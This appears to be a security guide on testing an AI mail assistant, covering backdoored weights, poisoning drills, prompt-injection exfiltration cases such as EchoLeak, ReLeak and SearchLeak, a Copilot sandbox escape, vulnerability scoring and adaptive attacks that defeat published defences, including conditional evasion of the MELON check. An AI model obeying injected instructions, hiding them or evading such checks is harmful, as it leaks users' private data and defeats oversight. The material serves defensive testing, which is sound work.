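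The rates aren't directly comparable because the models and backdoors differ, and because Khilar's method must identify a trigger token, which is harder. But they show how much a result depends on what the attacker knows about the detector.

Reese and colleagues similarly found that methods that read only the weights were fast and did best on small models, but became much less effective on large, complex ones. Searching for an input that activates the backdoor was slower and arguably more successful. Khilar cites one weight-based classifier whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

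Some detectors find prompts related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found prompts about deployment in a model whose trigger was a deployment marker, although none of the prompts set off the backdoor. Such prompts would still help a human tester, who could try variations on them. A trigger does not prove sabotage, however, because Reese and colleagues found that models can develop similar weaknesses when they learn a false shortcut from ordinary data.

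### Two dangers in one downloaded file

If the company downloads the mail assistant's base model from a public hub, the file can expose it to attack in two ways. Some file formats can store executable code as well as numbers, so loading the model can run an attacker's program on the company's server. The weights themselves can contain a backdoor that works through the model's normal computation.

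Exploit testers can use familiar methods to check a model file for malicious code. They scan the file for malware and load it on an isolated machine, where they watch for new processes, changed files and network connections. Microsoft recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence. A file format that holds only numbers removes much of the risk, though the program that reads it can still have bugs. These measures don't detect a backdoor in the weights, because a malware scanner looks for harmful code and the weights contain none.

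| | Malicious loading code | Backdoored weights |
|---|---|---|
| It acts when | A program loads the file | The trigger appears in the model's input |
| It can cause | Anything the loading account may do | Harmful text, or calls to tools that the model may use |
| A malware scan | Often finds it | Cannot find it |
| A safe test | Load the file on an isolated machine | Search for triggers and inspect the weights |
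| After discovery | Delete the file and check the machine | Replace the model and retrain from clean weights |

Tanveer shows how small the second kind of change can be. It took 332 seconds to make Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, produce a chosen word after a trigger. The change altered roughly 5,600 weights, or about 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position. A company that tried a handful of questions before accepting the file would not have noticed the change, although eight prompts are very few and the output was only a short marker word.

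A valid hash or signature doesn't settle the matter either, because both checks will pass if the publisher signed a backdoored model.

### Other ways into the weights

When a company sends its tickets to a fine-tuning service, an attacker may attack through the data or through the service. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface, using only poisoned examples. The model is old, so this result is weak evidence about current checks. A company that uses such a service usually can't download the finished weights, and without them it can't use Microsoft's scanner or Khilar's method.

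Annotators can also plant a backdoor through the reward signal by preferring harmful replies only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, as Rando and Tramèr did in work that Kaneko cites. Testers should therefore test the reward model itself on pairs of harmful and harmless replies, with various phrases in the prompt, before anyone uses it for training.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Compression often stores each weight with fewer digits. Both produce a model that nobody has tested. They may weaken a backdoor or leave it intact, and Tanveer warns against assuming either. In that study, the backdoor in Phi-2 still worked after a small amount of pruning, which removes weights that seem unimportant. The new file also has a different hash, so the company can't rely on the original publisher's signature.

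Training programs regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished weights, so that they can resume after a failure. Someone with write access could replace a checkpoint, and the company's training program would load the tampered weights if it resumed from that checkpoint. Correcting the access rights afterwards doesn't show which checkpoints are genuine.

### Tests of the training process

A poisoning drill shows whether the company would notice an attack. It uses a harmless behaviour, such as ending a summary with the name of a colour whenever an email contains an invented phrase.

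1. Copy the training setup to an isolated system and replace the mail tool with one that only records messages.
2. Prepare fine-tuning sets with 0, 25, 100 and 250 poisoned examples among the same clean tickets, and train three models on each.
3. Measure how often the behaviour appears with the phrase, without it, and with a similar phrase.
4. Send the same examples through the normal route for new data and record which check, if any, stops them.
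5. Train ten models with a dose that works and ten without poison. Give all 20 to a second team that doesn't know the phrase and ask which are poisoned.
6. Delete the models and the planted data.

The smallest number of poisoned examples that works determines how strict the company's limits on each data source have to be. If 25 examples are enough, a limit of 100 tickets per customer offers little protection. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggest that a drill with a few thousand clean tickets can predict a larger run fairly well, since the proportion of poisoned examples mattered so little. Even if the second team finds all ten poisoned models, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%, and that bound applies only to backdoors like the planted one.

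The company can extend the list of ticket hashes to the rest of the training process by keeping signed records. It signs the list, the hashes of the training code, settings, random seed, base model and every checkpoint, and each merged or compressed version of the model. The training program checks these signatures before it loads anything. Exploit testers try to load an altered copy, as with the tickets, and an older checkpoint with a valid signature, which the program should reject because it belongs to a different step. An independent engineer can also rerun a randomly chosen part of the training and compare the results, allowing for the small differences that parallel hardware causes even without tampering.

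Testers can also compare behaviour before and after fine-tuning. They give both models the same prompts and measure how far the probabilities for the next token have moved, often with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the old and new models give to token i. A value of zero means no change. Fine-tuning should change some answers, so testers need to know what is normal. Tanveer fine-tuned GPT-2 twice on the same data with different random seeds, and the two versions differed by 0.057 on average. The backdoored Phi-2 differed from the original by only 0.000015. The models are not the same, so this is not an exact comparison, but it shows that a low average can't rule out a backdoor.

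Comparing particular actions is more useful. Testers might run 1,000 recorded emails through both versions of the model and list every new recipient, search or tool call, then repeat this with different languages, writing styles and senders. If a new outside recipient appears, the release should wait until someone has explained it. Testers should repeat the comparison after merging or compressing the model, using the exact file that will go into service.

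To inspect the weights with Khilar's method, the company would train about five clean models from the same base, compute the corrected scores for the suspect, and test phrases built from the highest-ranked tokens. Subtracting the base model reveals only what fine-tuning has added. If the base model contained a backdoor when the company downloaded it, the suspect and the clean models all share it, and the subtraction largely hides it. The company therefore needs to scan the base model separately with a method that doesn't rely on a reference. It also needs to scan the finished assistant this way, because fine-tuning can activate a backdoor.

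## Testing systems in which model output triggers code

A mail assistant whose model weights contain no backdoor can still leak private mail, because a single email can carry hostile text to the model. The leak happens only when ordinary code reads the model's output, finds a tool call and runs it. Testers therefore have to follow the attack from the email through the model and into that code.

### One email, link by link

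The table follows the mail attack again, this time aimed at messages about a planned merger.

| Link in the attack | Test that would find the weakness | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The mail server delivers the email | Probably neither, because the email is valid | A spam filter, with luck |
| The assistant's code adds the email to the model's input | Exploit testing, by tracing which outside text reaches the model | Code that leaves out mail from strangers unless the employee selects it |
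| The model follows the email's instructions | Behavioural testing | Further training, marking of outside text, an input classifier |
| The search tool returns the merger messages | Exploit testing of the tool's rights | Code that withholds the tool once a stranger's text is in the input |
| The mail tool sends them with the employee's rights | Both | A list of permitted recipients, or the employee's confirmation |
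| The data leave the company | Exploit testing of outgoing connections | A block on unknown destinations |

Developers can make the model less likely to follow instructions in an attacker's email, but none of the controls for doing so works every time. Code that handles the model's output can block the resulting action. For example, a mail tool that accepts only addresses inside the company rejects the attacker's address regardless of what the email says.

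The employee's confirmation is a weaker control than it looks. If the model writes the question, a hijacked model can describe the stolen messages as a meeting reminder, so the mail tool's own code should show the real recipient and the full text. The tool should ask for confirmation only when something is unusual, such as a new recipient, because people who approve fifty harmless messages a day will probably stop reading them.

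Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate externally. It argues that a company can realistically restrict only the external communication. That is a little too strong, since the company could also keep strangers' mail out of some tasks, but the outbound channels, of which the mail tool is only one, are a good place to start.

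### EchoLeak, a behavioural weakness with a software number

Copilot could not send mail when Aim Security attacked it with EchoLeak, so the researchers used Copilot's answer to get the data out. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack in four steps.

1. The email read like a request to its human recipient, and the input classifier let it through.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the model followed the email and put private data into a web address in its answer. It wrote the link in a format that the output filter did not recognise.
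3. The address was that of a picture, so the employee's program requested it automatically, without a click.
4. The browser policy allowed pictures only from approved sites. The address therefore pointed to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which would fetch a page from anywhere and so passed the data on.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. An employee would have seen a broken picture at most.

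Only behavioural testers could have measured how often the model obeyed such an email. But exploit testers could have found the last three gaps without using the model, by writing an answer by hand, passing it through the filter and loading it in the employee's program.

EchoLeak received a single number, CVE-2025-32711, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The GCVE (2025) record lists it as "AI command injection" and assigns it to a general class of injection flaws, in which a program passes text on without neutralising the parts that another component will act on. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.5. Both rated the attack as needing no login and no user action. Microsoft's score is higher because it included an effect beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity, which the NVD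 did not count.

A CVE number usually identifies a defect that a corrected version of the software removes. Microsoft closed the route that Aim had found. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to do anything. But Copilot still processed strangers' emails and employees' questions as one text, so other researchers could look for another way to extract data.

### Later attacks on the same assistant

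The same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, found three more ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Cato published them on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. The team had used AI agents to write and test the hostile prompts. Each attack began with an email that the victim didn't have to open, and each got past Microsoft's protections against prompt injection.

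In one version, Copilot put the data into an image's web address, which Microsoft's search engine Bing then fetched. In another, it created a document containing a link that Microsoft's background systems opened. In the third, it ran Python code that bypassed the network limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain such code. Microsoft fixed all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

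Each of the three attacks received its own CVE number, although all of them depended on the model's failure to tell a stranger's text from an instruction. In effect, the numbers identify the different routes by which data could leave the system. Only one of the three had a public severity score when the article appeared, and that score, 8.6, was close to EchoLeak's. Cato's researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

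Another 2026 case shows how much an attack may depend on ordinary bugs. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack by the security company Varonis that started with a link to a genuine Microsoft site. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot treated the search text in it as instructions. Copilot's code made the answer safe only once it was complete, but the browser displayed the answer piece by piece and requested a picture before the safeguard ran. The data again got past the browser policy through Bing.

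Taler points out that the attack fails if any one of these links is missing. An exploit tester who found only the timing error might have considered it minor, because nobody would have known how to get hostile content into an answer. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but scored it at only 6.5, while the NVD gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes Microsoft's lower score to the click the attack required.

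Head Topics' Japanese report on ChatMate (2026) describes how the security company Rubrik hid instructions in a document, which led Copilot to break out of its code sandbox. Copilot got out through a path traversal flaw, in which a file path takes a program outside the folder it should stay in, in Microsoft's software for running isolated programs. The severity score of 8.8 was for this conventional software flaw, not for the hidden instructions. The sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine running it did, so someone who checked only the sandbox's settings would have wrongly concluded that no data could leave.

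When an assistant runs on a provider's servers, the company using it can't test every route by which data could leave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which ChatGPT's research agent leaked stolen data by visiting an address that contained it. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a block on the victim's own network could not have stopped it. OpenAI fixed the problem within about two months of receiving the report. A company that rents its assistant should therefore ask the provider which outside addresses the service can reach and who has tested that limit.

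### Two operations by Microsoft's testers

Microsoft's AI red team has deliberately combined the two kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues report an operation in which testers first used prompts in languages with little training text to identify an application's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the application write a script that called those functions and extracted private user data.

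A behavioural tester who had stopped after the first step would have reported a leak of function names, which sounds harmless. An exploit tester without those names would have found it harder to work out what the script should call. The two findings were much more serious together, so members of a joint team should share even minor findings the same day.

In the second case, the flaw was in supporting software rather than the model. The testers scanned the services behind a product that used AI to process videos and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. It had a known server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker choose requests for the server to send. The testers uploaded a crafted video file, and the server's reply revealed details of internal resources.

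A behavioural team would have been unlikely to find this flaw using prompts alone. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment without network access. The move is more valuable than the update because it also limits the damage from flaws in FFmpeg that nobody has found yet.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In a statement of 8 December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Many security staff see prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection and expect a similar fix.

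A program sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and then sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. If the visitor typed a command to delete the customer list, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds none.

The mail assistant's developers can imitate a separation between instructions and data by putting tags around each email and telling the model to obey nothing between them. But the tags and the instruction are tokens in the same sequence as the email, and the model's weights determine how much effect they have. David C notes that marking outside text this way makes attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and he warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

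A reviewer can confirm a repair for SQL injection by reading the code and checking that every query uses placeholders for user input. Testers cannot read a model's weights to confirm that it will ignore instructions inside text that tags mark as untrusted, so they have to test the repair by continuing to attack the model.

David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. The attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches may follow as companies build language models into most of their software.

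Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Such errors still occur, but layers of defence and safer design have largely contained them. The comparison is imperfect because compilers and processors can enforce memory limits, while no comparable mechanism exists inside a language model. Bullwinkel and colleagues still give much the same practical advice, which is that developers should assume a model that reads untrusted text can produce any output and may reveal any private information in its input.

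### Limiting what a stranger's text can cause

If the model may produce any output, ordinary code has to provide the protection by limiting what that output can do. David C names work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

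Under this rule, the mail assistant loses its search and mail tools as soon as it reads a stranger's email, because a stranger has no right to use either. The attack in the table then stops at the fourth link, whatever the model does. However, the rule also makes the assistant much less useful. An employee who asks it to read a customer's complaint and look up the earlier correspondence would have to do the search himself.

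A less strict design fixes the actions before the model reads any mail. If the employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to Anna, the code records the two steps and Anna's address, and allows nothing else. A hostile email can then change the summary's contents but not its recipient. The design can't handle requests such as "do what the customer asks", because the right action depends on the email. Anna's assistant might also read the summary and obey an instruction that the first assistant copied into it.

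Another option is to have a model without tools read the email and return one of a few fixed values. If the code accepts only eight categories of mail, the stranger who sent the email can influence at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of what follows, and the worst result is a wrong category. This protection is lost if the code accepts a free-text reply, because the reply can contain a complete new instruction.

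These designs limit the assistant's actions, but none of them prevents a false bank account number from appearing in a summary, and an employee who reads it may still act on it.

David C gives no figures for how much protection the restriction adds or how much usefulness it removes, and both depend on what a company wants its assistant to do. Testers can measure them by running a set of ordinary tasks and a set of tasks that include an attack, each with the restriction on and off. If the assistant completes 180 of 200 ordinary tasks without the restriction and 150 with it, the restriction lowers the completion rate by 15 percentage points. Testers should look at which tasks failed only with the restriction on, because a company may be willing to give up automatic replies to strangers but not searches of old mail.

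### Checking what the assistant did

Test results are easier to determine for an assistant with tools than for a chatbot. Judges can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply promised a refund, but testers can check the mail tool's record to see whether the assistant forwarded a message. They can also compare the mailboxes, files and permissions before and after each run, and check whether anything contacted a server they control.

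This oracle can still give wrong results. If the mail tool sends a message, the employee may have asked for it, so testers need to make the same request without the hostile email and compare the two runs. A search for a planted string will miss it if the model writes it backwards or splits it between two messages, so the destination is better evidence in those cases. If the model obeys the hostile email but a filter blocks the resulting message, testers should record both facts.

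The damage may also appear after the run has ended. The researcher at Embrace The Red used instructions planted in a document to make Copilot store a false preference in its long-term memory. Whenever the user mentioned a password in a later conversation, Copilot sent it to the researcher's server. According to Microsoft's documentation at the time, changes to this memory were not recorded in the audit log. Testers who checked only the conversation with the hostile document would have recorded a normal summary. Testers should also inspect the memory and then start a new conversation.

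The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used an oracle of this kind in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests with AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, a chat service and banking. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack, which succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks.

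The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on others, so they could not simply tailor them to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. Both measurements used the same model, so the 11% rate was due more to the age of the attacks than to the model's resistance.

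CAISI also tried five attacker tasks up to 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. As with Claude Opus 4.5, repetition helped much less than it would have if all cases had been equally hard. The average also doesn't reflect how harmful each task is. The agent downloaded and ran a malicious program more often than it stole a large set of files, but a company could hardly ignore the theft just because it succeeded less often.

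CAISI's staff had to spend several days working on AgentDojo itself, partly to correct errors in its scenarios. A program that checks a model's actions can also contain errors. Before testers trust its counts, they should try it on one run in which the attack certainly worked and one in which it certainly failed.

The model in that study is now old, but newer models have also proved vulnerable in a larger test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year later, analyses a public competition run by Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They succeeded against every model at least once.

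That result is weaker than it sounds, because the average model faced about 19,000 attempts and a single success was enough. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Most usefully for testers, attacks that worked on a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones, but rarely the other way round. A team with little time can therefore start with attacks that have succeeded against the most resistant models, then write new ones for its own assistant.

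### A working order for a joint test

The two teams can work on the isolated test copy of the mail assistant in the following order.

1. Both teams list every route by which outside text reaches the model, every tool it can call and every way in which data can leave, including pictures and links in its answers.
2. Exploit testers replace the model with a program that returns whatever they type, and try to cause each harm on the plan.
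3. Developers close the exits that this reveals, and exploit testers try them again.
4. Behavioural testers put the real model back and attack it with the classifier and other safeguards switched off. They start with known attacks and then write new ones.
5. They repeat the successful attacks with the safeguards on, many times each, and try to adapt the attacks that fail.
6. The teams combine their findings. If the model will write a certain kind of file and the code mishandles such files, they try to carry out the whole attack from a single email.
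7. Someone who did not take part looks through the ordinary logs for signs of the attacks.

Step 5 matters because a company can easily overestimate the protection that several safeguards in a row provide. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would let only one attack in 1,000 through if they failed independently, but EchoLeak's researchers designed one email to pass every safeguard in its way, and getting past one did not make the next harder to pass. The last step reflects advice from David C, who expects attackers to need several tries and recommends watching for failed tool calls. If a test team makes 300 failed calls and nobody notices, the team has found another weakness.

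### Testing the code as if the attacker controlled the model

The second step follows advice from several sources. David C tells designers to consider the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools, and Embrace The Red recommends "Assume Breach", which means planning as though the attacker were already inside. The replacement program applies this advice by letting testers write the model's output themselves, so they no longer need to persuade a model to produce it.

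| What testers make the "model" write | The code fails if |
|---|---|
| A search of another employee's mailbox | The search returns anything that the user may not read |
| A message to an outside address, after a stranger's email has entered the input | The mail tool sends it |
| A picture or link in every format that the employee's program can display | Any machine contacts the testers' server |
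| An answer in small pieces, with the forbidden part early | The browser acts on it before the filter has run |
| A tool call with an overlong value, or a file name that leads outside its folder | The code crashes or opens the wrong file |
| The same permitted call 10,000 times | Nothing limits or reports it |
| An instruction to store a new memory | The assistant stores it without telling the user or leaving a record |

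Except for timing errors, each of these attempts gives the same result every time, so testers need neither a judge nor a success rate. They can also use a fuzzer guided by coverage, as they can for attachments, because the code that reads tool calls has branches. The test takes little compute because no model has to run, and it would probably have exposed the routes by which data could leave in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

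The test may also reveal failures that no email could make the real model cause. Developers may object that such findings are unrealistic. They could be right about a particular case, but they have little reason to be confident, because every model in the competition obeyed an attacker at least once. A better reason to leave a failure unfixed is that the fix would remove something employees need.

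Testing the code's restrictions can't show what a hijacked model will do with the actions the code permits. If the assistant may write to a supplier, a hijacked model can send that supplier the director's mail, and the code will accept it as a valid message to an approved address. The model can also give an employee a false summary without calling any tool. Behavioural testers should devote most of their attempts to these cases. If the code reliably refuses to send mail to unknown addresses, they don't need thousands of trials to estimate how often the model would attempt it.

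## Rating, fixing and retesting what was found

Suppose the joint test of the mail assistant ends with two serious findings. Without logging in, exploit testers sent the web front end a malformed request that made the server run their commands. Behavioural testers, using an ordinary employee's account, told the assistant a fictional story. The assistant then sent a message from its shared address that asked a colleague, in the finance director's name, to approve a payment. This jailbreak worked in 24 of 120 attempts.

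Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix causes no new problems. They warn that red teaming becomes merely performative without these steps. The company can complete every step for the server flaw within days but may never have a final fix for the jailbreak.

### The server flaw, from report to release

The flaw is in an open-source package that unpacks web requests. Other companies use it too, so the company reports the flaw privately to the package's maintainers.

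1. The maintainers send the malformed request to a test server and confirm that it runs a command.
2. They rate the flaw's severity and obtain a vulnerability number for it.
3. A programmer finds the line that rebuilds a function call from whatever the request contains, and adds a check that accepts only a short list of functions.
4. The programmer turns the malformed request into a regression test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new.
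5. The maintainers release the corrected version, with an advisory that lists the vulnerable ones.
6. The company installs the new version. Its exploit testers repeat the attack, and someone searches the logs for signs that an intruder used the flaw earlier.

The code change may take a few hours. Its main side effect is to block legitimate requests for unlisted functions, which the package's ordinary tests should reveal.

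Replaying the old request is a sound regression test because the request keeps reaching the same check until someone changes the code. A reviewer can also read the check and work out which other requests it stops. The replay doesn't show whether the same mistake exists elsewhere in the package, so the programmer should also search for it. In Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug* (2026), Alec Summers of MITRE argues that fixing such patterns saves security teams recurring work, even on a tight budget.

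### What the numbers and the score record

Summers leads the work on two public lists, CVE and CWE. A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in particular versions of a product, so advisories and scanners can refer to it unambiguously. A CWE number identifies the kind of mistake behind it. The server flaw falls under CWE-502, deserialisation of untrusted data.

CVSS rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still common, the basic score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

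impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The other four factors cover where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to do something. A simple attack over the internet that needs no login or user action has an exploitability of 3.9. The server flaw causes a high loss of all three, so its impact is 5.9 and its score is 9.8. A different formula applies when the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and it gives React's flaw its score of 10.0.

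If an equally simple attack only reveals private mail, the score is 7.5, which is what the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak. The formula has no term for how often an attack works. A rater can only set the attack's complexity to low or high, and high would reduce the 7.5 to 5.9. Version 4.0, from 2023, adds another two-way choice for attacks that depend on special conditions, but still no success rate. The jailbreak is even harder to score, because a message that deceives a colleague isn't clearly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

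CVE numbers suit AI products best when the fault lies in the code around the model. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, that let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run in other users' names. The record attributes the flaw to the way GitLab assembled the agent's conversation, and it lists the affected versions so customers can check whether they are using one.

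CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists a more doubtful case in its *Common Weakness Enumeration*. The chat assistant in OpsTree's product REMS discloses its hidden instructions when a user tells it to ignore its rules, and this behaviour has a CVE number too. Anthropic does not try to prevent the same behaviour in Claude, and publishes Claude's hidden instructions itself. Both positions can be reasonable, because the harm depends on what an operator has put in the instructions.

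### How the maintainers have adapted the lists

In September 2025, the CWE Program (2025) added an entry for insecure inference settings, such as a sampling temperature that makes errors too frequent. The program's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, published in April 2026, lists 17 of the 944 weaknesses in CWE. Only four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are familiar ones such as path traversal and unsafe deserialisation.

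Two of the AI entries come close to describing a jailbreak. CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside text from the developer's instructions, and CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check a model's output. Both entries place the fault in the product around the model, not in its weights. According to the notes to the list, it is still difficult to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses that allow them, and many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from ordinary software weaknesses.

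Version 5.0 of CWE, announced on 28 October 2026 in the CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026), changed how entries record technical detail and relationships. By mid-November, CIRCL's copy of the CWE list showed 29 CVE records under CWE-1427. By comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of 70,135 new CVE records for 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025.

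The CVE Program has also been working out when an AI flaw should get a CVE number. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a working group drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. That supports assigning CVE numbers to flaws like GitLab's, but doesn't settle how to handle a jailbreak that works on a model outside any application.

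### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A dispute in June 2026 showed that a jailbreak's severity can affect who is allowed to use a model. Within days of the release of Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon and several other companies jailbroke it, apparently to extract information useful for cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, reports that the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model after Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness and take it offline. Anthropic then closed public access entirely.

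When Anthropic restored access, it proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS. Raters give a jailbreak points on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
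- How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters may raise the level, for example if no fix is expected, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets level 0 regardless of the other answers.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now get level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. Ratings on this scale can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same.

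The mail assistant's jailbreak would get level 0 or fall outside the scale, since any employee can write a fake payment request without help. The company may still consider it serious, because colleagues trust messages from the assistant's address. The company's own rating should state the possible harm, who could cause it and how often the attack worked. This story worked in 24 of 120 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 28% for its success rate.

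### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Sinha and colleagues argue that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Their example is adversarial images, which researchers have studied for more than a decade with little progress on making classifiers resistant to them. By contrast, a small code change fixes most software vulnerabilities.

They also give two counterexamples from conventional computing. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and working ahead. Even when the processor discards a wrong prediction, the work leaves traces in its memory cache from which an attacker can infer secrets. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which internet addresses they can reach. It was designed without a reliable way to verify these announcements, so a false one can divert traffic, but the internet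 depends on it too heavily to replace it. In both cases, engineers block known attacks, add safeguards that make new ones harder, and rely on several layers of defence.

Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, treating an unpatchable weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry. In their view, AI has one advantage over the Border Gateway Protocol because companies can still choose safer designs before insecure ones become entrenched.

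This division fits the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, where each route out of the system already has its own number. It is harder to apply to jailbreaks. Programmers can treat two crashes as one bug if the same code change fixes both, but nobody can predict which rewordings of a story a retrained model will refuse. For the mail assistant, counting each combination of harm and route as one vulnerability makes more sense than counting each successful wording.

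Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) consider jailbreaks more fixable than this suggests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Both views can be right if "class" means a family of similar prompts in one case and the general weakness in the other. The company has to attack the model again to find out how far a fix extends.

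### Why old attacks are a weak test of a model fix

A retrained model that refuses the original story may have learned to recognise that story, or its typical phrases, without becoming any less likely to write fake payment requests in response to other prompts. As with prompt injection, nobody can confirm the repair by reading the weights. Replaying the attack is still worthwhile because it can show that a later update has undone the fix, but a company that relies on this test alone will overestimate its protection.

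Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* how large the overestimate can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. They repeatedly proposed inputs, scored the results and improved the inputs, using gradients, a language model that learned from its scores, or an evolutionary search. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

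| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds instructions, marks part of the text or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate model classifies inputs or outputs | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Secret checks (2) | Tests whether outside text has changed what the model does | 95% for one; the attack got past the other in every case |

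The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated office environment that CAISI also used, had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, one of the trained defences. The adaptive search raised it to 96%. Against two of the prompting defences, the fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time and the adaptive search more than 95%. One of these defences repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on its task. The attackers got round it by presenting the harmful action as a necessary step in that task.

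One defence, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time with only a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from instructions in the outside text. An attack developed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Once the attackers knew how MELON worked, they added a condition that kept the agent from making the malicious call during the summary run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

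Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so faulty judging is unlikely to explain the results. However, they gave the attackers ample computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score, which an outsider often can't see. The defences also faced different tests, so their rates aren't comparable. The researchers showed that a determined attacker could break these defences, but they did not try to measure how much harder the defences made the attack.

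### Whether layered defences raise the attacker's cost

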